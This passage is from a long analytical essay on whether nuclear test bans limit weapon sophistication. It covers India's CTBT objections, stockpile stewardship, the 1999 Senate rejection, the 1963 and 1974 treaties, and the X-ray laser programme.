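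As a remedy, India proposed in June 1995 to widen the ban to any release of nuclear energy caused by assembling or compressing nuclear material. That wording would have covered subcritical experiments but not computer simulation, which releases no nuclear energy. It would also have been very hard to enforce. Mistry writes that even intrusive inspections could miss such laboratory work. India had spoken in 1993 of an "effective and verifiable" treaty, but by March 1996 it argued that the limits of verification should not restrict the treaty's aims.

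John Holum, who headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, answered that keeping old designs safe is "a far cry from the confident development of new ones". He expected the United States and others to abandon or severely cut back several projects under the treaty, including the X-ray laser and microwave weapons. Pakistan's ambassador, Munir Akram, who spoke after Ghose at the August meeting, also wanted a wider ban, but he thought even this treaty would help constrain new types of weapon and improvements to existing ones. He also accused India of hypocrisy, since it had called its 1974 nuclear test a peaceful explosion.

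The American ambassador, Stephen Ledogar, called India "insincere" and said it opposed the ban only to keep its nuclear option, RFE/RL (1996) reported. Ghose had given some grounds for this on 20 June, when she told the conference that India could not accept any restraint on its capability while other countries refused an obligation to eliminate their weapons. India carried out a series of tests in May 1998 and then offered to consider some of the treaty's undertakings. Its technical point does not depend on its sincerity. But a state that had tested only once stood to lose more from a ban than states that had tested hundreds of times, and this may explain both why India saw the inequality so clearly and why it wanted to stay out.

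### "End" or "constrain"

Because a ban on laboratory work would have been so hard to check, the Dutch chairman of the talks, Jaap Ramaker, and several non-aligned governments tried to put the aim of limiting weapon improvements in the preamble instead. Ramaker's draft of 28 May 1996 already referred to "constraining" such improvements, as the treaty does now. On 27 June, thirteen neutral and non-aligned states proposed that the preamble say the treaty should "end" the development and improvement of nuclear weapons. They also called for negotiations on eliminating the weapons by agreed dates. The United States, Britain and France rejected the proposal.

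The preamble uses the verb "constrain" to describe how a halt to explosions affects weapon improvement, so laboratories can go on refining warheads without contradicting it. If it had said "end", any further refinement would have gone against the treaty's stated purpose, although the operative articles would still have banned only explosions.

Rebecca Johnson, a disarmament campaigner who reported on the talks from Geneva, gives one reason in *Unfinished Business* (2009) why the stronger wording failed. The thirteen states needed India's support for the nuclear powers to take them seriously. But India had announced a week earlier that it could not join the treaty in its existing form, and it appeared unwilling to work with the thirteen. Many delegates concluded that it cared more about keeping its options open than about strengthening the treaty. India did win one concession, a provision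 that later review conferences should check whether the preamble's purposes are being met, but no such conference can meet until the treaty enters into force.

According to the official American analysis, which Mian quotes, the preamble's wording does not prohibit states from developing new types of nuclear weapons or improving existing ones. Some American conservatives read the same paragraph in the opposite way. Spring (2012), in *CTBT*, a commentary for the Heritage Foundation, called it a plea for "nuclear disarmament by atrophy" and claimed that the treaty's stated intent was to prohibit the work that keeps the American stockpile in order. That claim goes further than the text, which mentions only constraining improvement. Spring also predicted that supporters of the treaty would cite the paragraph against each step of that work. That prediction is more plausible, because India had already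 said in 1995 that refining warheads under a test ban would violate the ban's spirit.

### The law of 2015

A test ban might also limit weapons gradually, as designers retire and take their skills with them. Some of what a designer knows is hard to write down and may come only from designing and testing weapons. York, who had been the chief US negotiator, recalled that American opponents of a ban feared this loss in the late 1970s and wanted tests partly to keep experienced designers at the laboratories.

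In 2015 Congress tried to preserve those skills without nuclear tests. A defence law that President Obama signed that November created the Stockpile Responsiveness Program. It requires the government to "continually exercise" all the skills needed to design, certify, produce and deploy nuclear weapons. Experienced designers must pass their knowledge to the next generation. The laboratories must periodically demonstrate their abilities, including through prototypes, flight tests and plans for certifying a warhead without a nuclear explosion. They must also shorten the time from design to prototype. The law does not require any particular new warhead, and when Mian wrote in 2016 the programme apparently had no money.

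Mian reads the law as committing the United States to keeping nuclear weapons for as long as it wants. The law weakens any hope that a ban alone will make weapons expertise die out. But lawmakers seem to have expected the skills to fade without practice, which gives some support to the view that a ban puts pressure on weapons laboratories.

### Controlling the material instead

Mian himself preferred a treaty banning nuclear weapons outright. A committee of the United Nations General Assembly voted 123 to 38 in October 2016 to open negotiations on one, but no nuclear-armed state has joined the resulting treaty. He still wanted to keep the 1996 test ban treaty, and he thought a wider ban would look more achievable if it were in force.

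Mian also argued that controls on fissile material, the highly enriched uranium and plutonium that every nuclear weapon needs, would constrain states more than a test ban, because a state can build a weapon without testing it but not without the material. In 1997 a National Academy of Sciences committee estimated that, in a world that had eliminated its warheads, the nuclear powers and probably a dozen or more other countries could make a dozen simple fission weapons in as little as a few months in an emergency. Mian adds that they would need to have the material. He therefore wants states to reduce and eventually eliminate their stocks, and to stop producing and using the material for any purpose.

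Controls on fissile material would limit the number of weapons a state could build more directly than their sophistication. They would also work better alongside a test ban. States have used tests to learn how to build bombs with less material, so a state with little material would have more reason to test.

In March 1995 the Conference on Disarmament agreed to set up a committee to negotiate on fissile material, but governments could not agree on what it should cover, and the mandate left the question open. According to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, Pakistan and many non-aligned countries wanted to include existing stocks, while the five recognised nuclear powers, Israel and India wanted to deal only with future production. Mian reported in 2016 that twenty years of efforts to start negotiations had failed, and that Pakistan had blocked the necessary consensus for at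 least the last ten of those years.

India also had doubts about the idea. In the United Nations' *Press Conference Sponsored by India* (1996), Ghose said that too much fissile material already existed and that the problem now was the weapons themselves. Her objection is an argument against a treaty that only stops new production. Mian's proposal would avoid it by reducing existing stocks, but governments have been least able to agree on those stocks.

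## The case that test bans weaken the states that keep them

India objected to the 1996 treaty because it left American laboratories free to improve their weapons. Many of the people who ran those laboratories also opposed test bans, but they feared, like many military chiefs and conservative analysts, that a ban would gradually ruin the weapons the United States already had. They argued that warheads deteriorate in storage, that designers lose their skills if they never test, and that engineers cannot make some safety improvements without a nuclear explosion. They also expected the United States to obey a ban that other countries would break.

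In *Test Ban Treaty, Take Two* (2009), Christopher Ford, a former US Special Representative for Nuclear Nonproliferation, describes the outcome these critics feared as creeping self-disarmament. The arsenal would decay whether or not this was in the country's interest, and no official would have to propose it or answer for it. Ford explains that Cold War designers tuned American warheads very finely to get the most performance from small packages. These warheads might therefore lose more performance as they aged than the simpler ones other countries built.

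### Who opposed a ban in 1979 and 1980

Objections of this kind had already helped defeat one treaty. In January 1977, President Carter accepted the goal of ending all tests. When York became the chief American negotiator two years later, the delegations had settled nearly all the general points and about half the details. York thought they could finish in six months if their governments had the political will.

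The talks failed, and York blamed officials in his own government. In a memoir that Mian quotes, he recalls that most of the military, including the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, opposed the treaty "openly and strongly". Essentially all the permanent civilian staff who worked on nuclear weapons opposed it too.

These officials said that the United States needed an occasional full-scale test to show that old weapons still worked, and that even rebuilt weapons would need one. They also wanted tests to make bombs safer, to fit warheads to new missiles and aircraft, and to study the effects of explosions. York thought their most important reason was perhaps to keep experienced designers at the laboratories. He was negotiating for the treaty, so his account represents one side. Relations with the Soviet Union also broke down after it invaded Afghanistan in December 1979,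 so domestic opposition may not fully explain the treaty's failure.

### Ageing warheads

Both sides agree that warheads age. Garwin, who supported the 1996 treaty, wrote that a weapon was unlikely to work after 100 years if technicians did nothing but regularly replace its short-lived tritium gas. The two sides disagree about whether engineers can find and repair the damage without a nuclear explosion. James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary, told the Senate in 1999 that confidence in the arsenal would inevitably decline, according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium*. In Robinson, Foster and Scheber (2012), *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, Paul Robinson, a former director of the Sandia weapons laboratory, said that an inspector may miss a defect in a warhead just as a doctor may miss an illness that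 has no symptoms yet.

In response, Garwin proposed to inspect and remanufacture the weapons. Each year American engineers took apart eleven weapons of every type in the stockpile, X-rayed them and tested the parts. He wanted the government to treat every part as having a limited life and to replace it on a schedule or at the first sign of change. Some parts would need replacing after 20 years and others after 40. A fixed schedule partly meets Robinson's objection, because technicians would replace old parts even if no one had noticed a defect. But they could still make a mistake in the new part, which is one reason Garwin was wary of changing a tested design.

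In 1993, the American weapons laboratories told the government that their country's warheads were too highly refined to last without tests, and that Russian ones would fare better under a ban. They wanted to design replacements with wider margins between success and failure. *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing* (von Hippel, 2019) reports that by 2008 most of the American weapons establishment had changed its mind and concluded that engineers understood the existing designs well enough to keep them reliable indefinitely without testing. Engineers had also widened the margins in the existing warheads.

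In 2012 the National Research Council found that the United States was better able to maintain its stockpile without nuclear tests than a National Academies committee had expected in 2002. It judged that engineers had refurbished warheads satisfactorily, and that the country could keep the stockpile safe and reliable for the foreseeable future if it had enough money and a national commitment. It also warned that recent inspections had not produced the data needed for future studies of ageing, and that a shrinking share of the weapons budget was going to technical work.

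Critics thought the government would not meet those conditions. Thomas Scheber, a former Pentagon official who spoke alongside Robinson, called the money and commitment "a huge qualification" and said he had not seen either for two decades. John Foster, a former director of the Livermore laboratory, said the government refurbished warheads so rarely that their average age had risen steadily for 20 years. Los Alamos had just lost 557 employees because it expected a $300 million shortfall. These complaints are serious, but they concern money and management, which a government could fix without nuclear testing.

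Since the 1990s American officials have also reviewed the stockpile every year and certified whether it is safe and reliable. At a 1998 Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs hearing, *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty and Nuclear Nonproliferation*, John Holum said that Congress had received the second certificate that February. In 2019 von Hippel wrote that the reviews still found every weapon type safe and reliable, with no need for a test. The laboratory directors who advise on the certificates know the weapons better than almost anyone. But their judgements rest on inspections and calculations that the sceptics distrust, so the certificates are unlikely to persuade someone who thinks only an explosion can reveal a fault.

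A related dispute concerns the warheads' plutonium cores. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for American warheads, is trying to make new cores much faster. *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits* (Spaulding and Asplund, 2026) argues that the agency is fixing a problem that leading scientists say does not exist. Spaulding reports that in summer 2026 the agency reversed its decision to withhold a summary of a study of ageing plutonium by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government.

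### Skills and safety

A September 1963 letter to President Kennedy, printed in *Overcoming Risks and Disadvantages of Test Ban Treaty*, reminded him of his own warning that the government of a free society could not keep first-rate scientists preparing for an experiment that might never take place. Foster made a similar argument in 2012, saying that laboratory staff could not practise the whole job, from the first design to production and flight tests, because Congress had refused to pay for new warhead designs. But no test ban required Congress to refuse.

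The National Research Council agreed that skilled staff were essential and recommended keeping weapons scientists interested with related work, such as tracing the origin of nuclear material and countering the spread of weapons. Nobody can easily check whether people trained this way have the same judgement as scientists who saw their predictions fail in a test.

The safety argument is weaker. Under the 1992 law that suspended American testing, the government could carry out up to 15 more tests by September 1996 to fix specific safety and reliability problems. According to von Hippel, the only new safety feature the laboratories proposed was accident-resistant explosive in the warheads of submarine missiles. The Navy had already vetoed it while tests were still legal, because it might make the warheads larger and heavier, which would shorten the missiles' range. The National Research Council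 later found that engineers could also consider making warheads safer without nuclear tests, by reusing or replacing nuclear components.

### The cost of obeying alone

In 1995 the Clinton administration considered banning even the smallest nuclear explosions. The laboratories asked it to allow tests up to a limit somewhere below one kiloton, so they could check whether the first stage of a thermonuclear weapon worked, but the administration chose a limit of zero. Robinson told the Senate four years later that the United States would be at "an intolerable disadvantage" if it kept to zero while others tested just below the level instruments could detect. Those countries could then prove that their warheads worked, which American engineers could not do by inspection alone.

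This argument is hard to dismiss because small explosions are hard to detect. Ford notes that a commission appointed by Congress reported in 2009 that Russia was "apparently" conducting secret low-yield tests and that China was "possibly" doing the same. The argument came up again in late 2025, when President Trump ordered testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) discusses the confusion that followed over whether he meant nuclear explosions or missile tests.

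The disadvantage to a state that keeps a test ban depends on what a state that cheats can learn. The National Research Council judged that experiments with a very small nuclear yield would be of limited value to the United States, which has better tools. Russia has long experience of such experiments and might use them to maintain or modernise its stockpile, but the Council thought they were unlikely to take its strategic weapons beyond the range of designs it had already tested. Robinson could accept all of this and still worry that Russia would be more certain of its old warheads than the United States was of its own. The Council replied that American engineers could get the same assurance by other means.

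The United States could also lose its lead by resuming tests. Losey (2025), in *Experts*, reports agreement among specialists that other countries would follow if the United States resumed full tests, and would get a chance to catch up. Robinson and these specialists can both be right, because Robinson compared a ban that everyone obeys with a ban that others break, while the specialists compared the present restraint with a world in which everyone tests. An American government has to judge how much others are cheating and whether they would test more if it resumed.

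Spring (1999) argued in *Why the Administration's Stockpile Stewardship Will Harm the U.S. Nuclear Deterrent* that a test ban would weaken the United States even if nobody cheated. The government was promising to keep its old weapons safe and reliable, but not to keep them effective as their targets changed. If an enemy strengthened its missile silos or put its missiles on trucks and trains, designers could not test a new warhead to destroy them. Spring thought the old weapons would eventually be good only for attacking cities.

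Spring expected the ban to keep new weapons out of service, so his complaint supports the view that test bans limit sophistication. Ford expected the ban to have less effect, because he thought designers would turn to weapons that did not need tests. He suggested, for example, that a rugged gun-type bomb might suit an attack on a deep bunker. He therefore believed both supporters and opponents overrated the treaty. If he was right, a ban would harm American forces less than Spring feared, but it would also be less effective at holding back other countries.

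### The safeguards of 1963

American presidents answered these objections with arguments and with promises to the military and the laboratories, first about continued testing and later about money.

In early 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1963) told Defense Secretary Robert McNamara that a complete ban would deny the United States important new weapons that the Soviet Union could develop through secret underground tests. They opposed any treaty that did not let the United States legally conduct tests too small to detect. After Khrushchev proposed to leave underground tests out of the ban, their main objection no longer applied. *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara* (1963) records that they no longer saw a need for inspectors on Soviet territory if underground testing stayed legal.

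The chiefs still found disadvantages. In the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, dated August 1963, they concluded that the United States could not overtake the Soviet lead in very powerful weapons under the treaty. The Soviet Union, meanwhile, could probably catch up in small battlefield weapons by testing underground. They accepted this partly because they hoped the treaty would divide the Soviet Union from China and slow the spread of the bomb. What worried them most was "euphoria in the West", which might make the public less willing to pay for defence. They asked for four safeguards:

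1. Comprehensive and aggressive underground testing, to improve American weapons in every area of military importance.
2. Modern laboratories and research programmes that would attract and keep good scientists.
3. The facilities to resume tests in the atmosphere promptly.
4. Better means of detecting violations and following Soviet and Chinese nuclear work.

In *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views* (1963), Kennedy promised that underground testing would be "vigorously and diligently carried forward" and that strong laboratories would go on developing weapons. The Senate approved the treaty two weeks later.

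These promises did weaken the treaty as a limit on sophistication. Kennedy won the military's support by promising to continue underground tests, which designers needed to improve their weapons. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, concludes that the treaty helped both superpowers develop weapons by making underground tests routine. In the late 1970s the Joint Chiefs were still citing the 1963 promises, known as safeguards, when they called for an aggressive programme of underground tests while Carter was trying to ban them.

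### Stockpile stewardship

In the 1990s the government made a similar bargain, this time offering money in place of tests. In spring 1993 officials asked Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary to approve all 15 tests that the law allowed. She first called a meeting, where von Hippel and other outsiders argued that the tests had little technical justification. The physicist Sidney Drell thought the tests were politically necessary, because the laboratory directors would not support a treaty without them. As von Hippel remembers it, once it became clear that O'Leary was unconvinced, Sandia's director, Al Narath, said the laboratories could agree with her if they received as much money for not testing as they had for testing.

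O'Leary decided against the tests. The defence secretary, the secretary of state and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs all disagreed with her, but President Clinton took her side. The laboratories then helped design stockpile stewardship, a programme that keeps warheads reliable through inspection, simulation and laboratory experiments instead of nuclear explosions. The White House guaranteed the Energy Department's weapons programme at least $3.6 billion a year and gave the laboratories great freedom in spending it.

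Each director chose large investments. The most expensive was Livermore's National Ignition Facility, which uses 192 lasers to study fusion on a tiny scale. Garwin gave its cost as $1.3 billion in 1997, and von Hippel later put it at $3.5 billion. Some officials had thought the country no longer needed Livermore after the Cold War, and the project gave the laboratory a reason to stay open. Garwin thought only part of the facility's work had much to do with maintaining warheads, and he worried that new machines would take money and good people away from inspection and repair.

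By 1999 stewardship cost $4.5 billion a year, as Garwin had expected. Twenty years later, the Energy Department's inflation-adjusted spending on nuclear weapons was well above Cold War levels, although the number of operational American warheads had fallen by about 80 percent. Von Hippel blames some of the increase on poor management at the department's weapons agency, so giving up tests does not explain all of it. Still, the spending is evidence against the old fear that a halt to testing would make the country unwilling to pay for its arsenal.

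Clinton added six safeguards in August 1995. They closely followed the 1963 list, and the one on laboratories repeated the old wording almost exactly, but they called for experiments instead of underground tests. Clinton also promised that he would be prepared to leave the treaty and test if officials could no longer certify a type of weapon critical to the American deterrent.

This bargain left more of the restraint in place than Kennedy's had. The laboratories received money and machines but no permission to set off nuclear explosions. Von Hippel wrote in 2019 that the United States had introduced no new warhead designs since the Cold War, though later programmes have made that description debatable. The money made the ban easier to leave, because it kept the laboratories ready to design and test again. But it also made leaving less likely, because engineers who can repair an ageing warhead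 do not need to ask for a test. Without an arrangement of this kind, Clinton might have had no ban at all, given what happened to Carter's talks.

### The Senate vote of 1999

Despite the bargain, the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty on 13 October 1999 by 51 votes to 48, with one senator voting "present", according to the Congressional Record's *Closing Remarks of Debate and Roll Call Vote* (1999). The treaty fell 19 votes short of the two-thirds majority it needed, and only four Republicans voted for it.

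Opponents' two main objections were that other countries could test without being caught and that the stewardship programme might not keep American warheads reliable. Schlesinger also objected that the treaty would ban tests for ever, even though the programme would not be fully working for another ten years. Some senators doubted that the treaty would do much to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

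The laboratory directors told senators that the country was entering "uncharted waters" and that nobody could guarantee success. Under questioning, they said they supported the treaty, provided that Congress fully funded stewardship and adopted the six safeguards. A day later, they said in a joint statement that they were confident a fully supported programme could maintain the deterrent without tests. But in 2012 Robinson, one of the three directors, said he was proud that the Senate had rejected the treaty.

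Party politics shaped the vote as well. Republican leaders had held back hearings for two years, then offered 18 hours of debate and a vote within twelve days. Senator Jon Kyl had quietly collected promises to vote against the treaty beforehand. A commentary printed in the Congressional Record (1999) the day before the vote said that opposition from Richard Lugar, an influential Republican, had given the treaty the "kiss-of-death". Clinton called the result partisan politics of the worst kind, while the majority leader, Trent Lott, said that thoughtful senators had found the treaty impossible to verify.

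Many senators who voted against the treaty did not want to resume testing. International Information Programs' *Congressional Report* (1999), a US government summary published two days after the vote, found a consensus among Republican senators that the country should continue its moratorium. They objected mainly to a permanent legal commitment. The moratorium also kept the United States from testing, but a later president could end it without withdrawing from a treaty.

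## What the partial limits of 1963 and 1974 changed

From 1963 until the 1990s, governments limited nuclear testing without ending it. Supporters of test bans say that designers need test explosions to build advanced weapons they can trust. If so, weapons should have kept improving where the treaties still allowed useful tests and stalled where they didn't. Critics who think laboratories find ways around test bans would expect a smaller difference.

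### Testing moved underground

*Nuclear explosions, 1945–2017*, Fedchenko's 2018 survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), lists known explosions by country and year. The totals below are sums of its yearly figures and exclude the two bombs dropped on Japan. "Above ground" includes a few underwater tests.

| Country | Above ground, to 1963 | Underground, to 1963 | Above ground, 1964–1996 | Underground, 1964–1996 |
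|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 215 | 132 | 0 | 683 |
| Soviet Union | 219 | 2 | 0 | 494 |
| Britain | 21 | 2 | 0 | 22 |
| France | 4 | 5 | 46 | 155 |
| China | 0 | 0 | 23 | 22 |
| India | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 459 | 141 | 69 | 1,377 |

States carried out 600 tests by the end of 1963 and 1,446 in the next 33 years. The yearly average rose from about 32 to about 44, but no later year came close to the 178 explosions of 1962. The early average is low partly because the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing for nearly three years from late 1958.

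The United States was better prepared to test underground because it had far more practice. In 1964 it carried out 45 underground tests and the Soviet Union nine, but by 1971 their annual totals were almost equal.

Other counts differ slightly. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*, an older official list gives the United States 1,030 tests, while newer editions give 1,054 because they add 24 joint tests with Britain. Bergkvist and Ferm (2000) warn that some of the data in *Nuclear Explosions 1945-1998*, one of the sources for SIPRI's table, could be wrong, but errors would have to be enormous to change the overall pattern.

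American officials had reason to expect weapons work to continue. In *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology (Wiesner)*, Kennedy's science adviser reported an expert panel's conclusion that an underground-only rule would not "seriously" impair the range of development tests, though some would become harder and more expensive.

According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Limited or Partial Test Ban Treaty (LTBT/PTBT)* (2016), the State Department has since acknowledged that the treaty had little practical effect on nuclear weapons development. The historian Richard Rhodes agrees that it did little to limit the superpowers' arms race, but thinks it helped slow the spread of the bomb by making tests much more expensive. By 1990 a single American underground test cost between $10 million and $70 million, according to Fenstermacher. The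 superpowers could afford hundreds of tests at that price, but a poorer country might not have been able to afford even a short series.

The treaty also made a complete ban less urgent. Kimball and Boese argue that once fallout declined, the public put less pressure on governments to go further. SIPRI's *Ten Years of the Partial Test Ban Treaty 1963–1973* (1973) said that the three original parties' pledge to seek an end to all tests had "remained a dead letter".

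### What the 1963 treaty closed off

The treaty did stop states from testing very large bombs. On 30 October 1961 the Soviet Union exploded the Tsar Bomba, a bomb of about 50 megatons. Its designers had planned it for 100 megatons but halved its yield for the test, which greatly reduced the fallout. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, it remains the largest bomb ever tested because the treaty prohibited further tests of this kind.

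States could not move such tests underground. The fireball of a 50-megaton explosion has a radius of about three miles, while the world's deepest mine is only two and a half miles deep, as the historian Alex Wellerstein notes in *An unearthly spectacle* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2021).

In public, American officials called such weapons pointless. The radius of a bomb's blast damage grows only with the cube root of its yield. A 10-megaton bomb does medium damage out to 9.4 miles, and a 100-megaton bomb out to 20.3 miles. The larger bomb weighs roughly ten times as much but damages less than five times the area, so an air force would do better to carry several smaller ones.

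In private, officials were more interested in very large weapons. In March 1963 McNamara, with the Joint Chiefs' agreement, set a formal requirement for the most powerful bomb that a B-52 could carry. A few months later he told Congress that the United States had "no great interest" in very large weapons. According to Wellerstein, even after the treaty the Defense Department secretly thought these weapons were much better than smaller ones for destroying deep bunkers. The government prepared to test a bomb of 50 to 100 megatons within 90 days if the treaty collapsed, and it kept the special test equipment for about ten years.

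The treaty blocked these tests while the military still wanted them, but it was only part of the reason the United States never built the bomb. The laboratories said they could enlarge an existing weapon to about 50 megatons without testing it and deliver the first one in 1966. The treaty allowed this. But Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, warned that large weapons would take more effort than any previous weapons project, and he would not proceed without the president's explicit order. Meanwhile the military came to rely on smaller warheads, which could go on submarines or be mounted several to a missile. By 1968 interest in the huge bombs was fading.

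The treaty allowed designers to test smaller warheads underground, so the arsenal shifted toward them. This might have happened anyway, because smaller warheads had military advantages.

The treaty also prevented full tests of weapon effects. The Federation of American Scientists' *Senate Approves Test Ban* (1963) reports that opponents at the Senate hearings asked for atmospheric tests for purposes besides very large bombs. They wanted to know whether American missile silos would survive an attack, how to build an effective missile defence, and whether American warheads could get through a Soviet one. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had warned in April that recent tests had taught the Soviet Union more about explosions at high altitude. Senator John Stennis, whose subcommittee had studied these questions for a year, decided to vote against the treaty because of the military risks. His speech is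 in the CIA's *Interim Report on Military and Technical Implications of the Partial Test Ban* (1963).

McNamara and the scientists who supported the treaty replied that the armed forces could manage without these tests. McNamara thought that building many strong silos and spreading them widely would make up for any uncertainty about how well each one would withstand an attack. Harold Brown, the Pentagon's research director, said that the main difficulties in missile defence were detecting warheads, telling them apart from decoys and hitting them, and that nuclear tests would help little with any of these. McNamara accepted that the government could not fully test underground whether a warhead would survive the blast from a defensive missile, but said it could test the effects of radiation there.

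The 1963 treaty also ended full tests of complete weapon systems. In 1962 the United States had launched a missile with a live warhead and exploded it, its first test of a whole system together. Under the treaty it could still explode a warhead underground and fly the missile with an inert one, but it could not combine the two in one test. American officials still wanted some of the forbidden tests, and they kept planning experiments on the electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy from a nuclear explosion that can damage electronics. But the armed forces went on deploying missiles without any of these tests. They could accept a gap in their knowledge when they had separate evidence for each part and could compensate with more weapons or wider safety margins.

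### France and China

The Federation of American Scientists reported that more than 90 countries joined the three original parties to the 1963 treaty within weeks, but France, China, Albania and North Korea refused to sign.

China's refusal was a serious setback for Kennedy. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes his fear of a Chinese bomb as a central reason for seeking a test ban. His advisers hoped that a treaty would put China under international pressure to stop, or at least isolate it. They also considered joint military action with the Soviet Union. But in October 1962 a senior CIA official, Ray Cline, predicted that the Soviet government probably could not change China's mind. When the American negotiator raised the Chinese programme in Moscow in July 1963, Khrushchev showed no interest in acting against it.

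China tested its first nuclear weapon in October 1964, a year after the treaty took effect, and its first thermonuclear weapon in 1967. France, which had tested fission bombs since 1960, followed with a thermonuclear test in 1968. France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974, and China until 1980.

The size of the Chinese explosions also shows how far the programme had moved beyond basic bombs. *Total Nuclear Testing Yields* puts the combined yield of China's 23 atmospheric tests at 21.9 megatons, an average of nearly one megaton each. According to Fedchenko, the largest pure fission device the United States is publicly known to have tested yielded about half a megaton.

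The 1963 treaty bound the countries that already had thermonuclear weapons, but not France, which had only fission bombs, or China, which had no bomb. A limit that binds only the countries already ahead does not keep the others at a lower level of capability. Public disapproval alone did not stop either France or China from developing thermonuclear weapons.

China could also have continued its programme legally after signing, because the treaty allowed underground tests. Some of Kennedy's advisers recognised that a new nuclear state could develop weapons this way but, according to Burr and Montford, still thought the treaty worth trying. India set off its first nuclear explosion underground in 1974. Signing might still have slowed China, since underground tests cost more and the largest Chinese explosions would have been very hard to contain. We can therefore learn little from the 1963 treaty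 about what a limit with wider membership and no underground exception might have achieved.

### A ceiling above the useful tests

The United States and the Soviet Union began observing the 1974 treaty's 150-kiloton limit in 1976. From the start of that year, the United States carried out 250 more tests and the Soviet Union 280, by Fedchenko's figures. Soviet underground testing peaked at 31 tests a year in 1978 and 1979, despite the promise to keep tests to a minimum. American testing had fallen from 56 in 1968 to 22 in 1974, so most of its decline came before the treaty.

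The 1.1-megaton B-83 bomb entered service in 1984, when its yield was more than seven times that of the largest test either government allowed itself. Officials accepted the bomb at full yield based on tests at reduced yield.

Both countries had relied on reduced-yield tests for years. The Soviet Union tested its 100-megaton design at half power, and the United States fielded a bomb of about 25 megatons, the Mark 41, without ever testing it at full yield. In October 1961 Seaborg told Kennedy that a test of no more than 10 megatons could establish the reliability of a 100-megaton bomb, an even larger ratio of full to tested yield than the B-83's. In 1962 the American government boasted that it reduced fallout by testing warheads below full yield.

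Tests at reduced yield work because a thermonuclear weapon releases its energy in stages, and designers can learn much from the early ones. The 1974 ceiling of 150 kilotons was fifteen times the roughly 10 kilotons that Fenstermacher thought ample for work on a new first stage. It stopped designers from testing a large bomb at full yield but still let them run the smaller tests from which they learned how to build one.

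A threshold set this far above the level at which designers learn can limit weapons only if designers cannot predict how a larger version would perform, or if officials refuse to rely on the prediction. American officials were willing to rely on it for the B-83, so the critics are right that designers can work around a partial limit. But the designers did so through legal tests, which fits the supporters' view that they need explosions. We cannot tell from the B-83 whether they could have produced such a bomb with no tests at all.

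The example also involves a familiar type of weapon. By 1984 the United States had been building hydrogen bombs for three decades and could compare new results with hundreds of past tests. Fenstermacher doubted that designers could extrapolate as safely for weapons based on a new physical principle.

### The X-ray laser

The X-ray laser was the best known of the nuclear directed-energy weapons, which would channel part of an explosion's energy toward a distant target. In the 1980s the US Energy Department and the organisation running President Reagan's missile defence programme were examining five such ideas. The others were microwave weapons, lasers using visible or similar light, particle beams, and a device that would fire a spray of fast-moving material. At least three of the five reached nuclear testing. Fenstermacher estimated that there had been about six X-ray laser tests by the end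 of 1987, but marked the figure as uncertain because much of the work was secret.

A formal research programme for all these weapons began in 1985 and received $350 million in each of fiscal years 1987 and 1988. Energy Secretary John Herrington told Congress that its main purpose was to understand what the Soviet Union might be able to build. Other officials were openly enthusiastic, and one said that the fast-moving-material weapon would be "incredible" if it proved feasible.

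These weapons needed more testing than an ordinary warhead because designers did not yet know whether the basic idea worked. They might also have needed larger explosions, because an X-ray laser might not work efficiently at a small yield, and results from a small version might not predict how a full-sized one would behave. In that case the method used for the B-83 would fail, and even the 150-kiloton ceiling could become a serious obstacle.

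Designers would also have had to show that a beam could hit its target. They could not properly test underground how a narrow beam would travel over long distances or pass through air that other nuclear explosions had disturbed. Fenstermacher thought that without atmospheric tests, which the 1963 treaty banned, designers might never be able to finish such weapons or judge how dangerous they were. The treaty therefore hindered weapons that its negotiators had not been trying to stop.

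People who favoured tighter limits disagreed about how much a lower yield ceiling would help. The Federation of American Scientists argued that a limit of one kiloton or more would not end Reagan's missile defence programme, or even the nuclear weapons within it. Fenstermacher was more hopeful about such a limit, at least while designers did not understand the physics. The Federation also thought the Soviet government preferred a complete ban to a low limit partly because it wanted to stop the whole missile defence programme. Donald Kerr, a former director of Los Alamos, told Congress in 1985 that a complete ban would certainly prevent the United States from developing a new generation of nuclear weapons, but might not prevent the Soviet Union from doing so.

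American support for the weapons began to weaken before either government had agreed to a complete test ban. Congress reduced funding for the directed-energy programme to $330 million in fiscal year 1989 and $220 million in 1990, more than a third below its peak. A ban on testing cannot explain these cuts, because the United States could still legally test and carried out 19 tests in 1989 and 1990.

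In 1992 Fetter doubted that X-ray lasers would ever work, and pointed out that an enemy could defeat them with missiles whose engines burned out below 80 kilometres, because the beam could not penetrate the atmosphere below that height. He thought the laser would be more useful for destroying satellites just before an attack, and considered this a good reason to ban tests before anyone built one.

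By then, Fetter wrote, nuclear weapon development was at a standstill in both the United States and Russia. The last Soviet test was in October 1990, and the United States stopped testing in September 1992. Without nuclear tests, designers could not revive the X-ray laser, but poor technical prospects and shrinking budgets had already weakened the programme while testing was legal. The X-ray laser is therefore better evidence that a test ban can keep a weakened programme from recovering than that it can stop a weapon a government is determined to build.

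## What has been built since explosive testing stopped

The five recognised nuclear powers carried out their last acknowledged test explosions between October 1990 and July 1996. India and Pakistan stopped in May 1998, and North Korea has not tested since September 2017. In *World nuclear forces*, a survey for SIPRI, Kristensen and Korda (2026) found that all nine nuclear-armed states were still strengthening their arsenals in 2025, and that what governments call modernisation goes well beyond upkeep.

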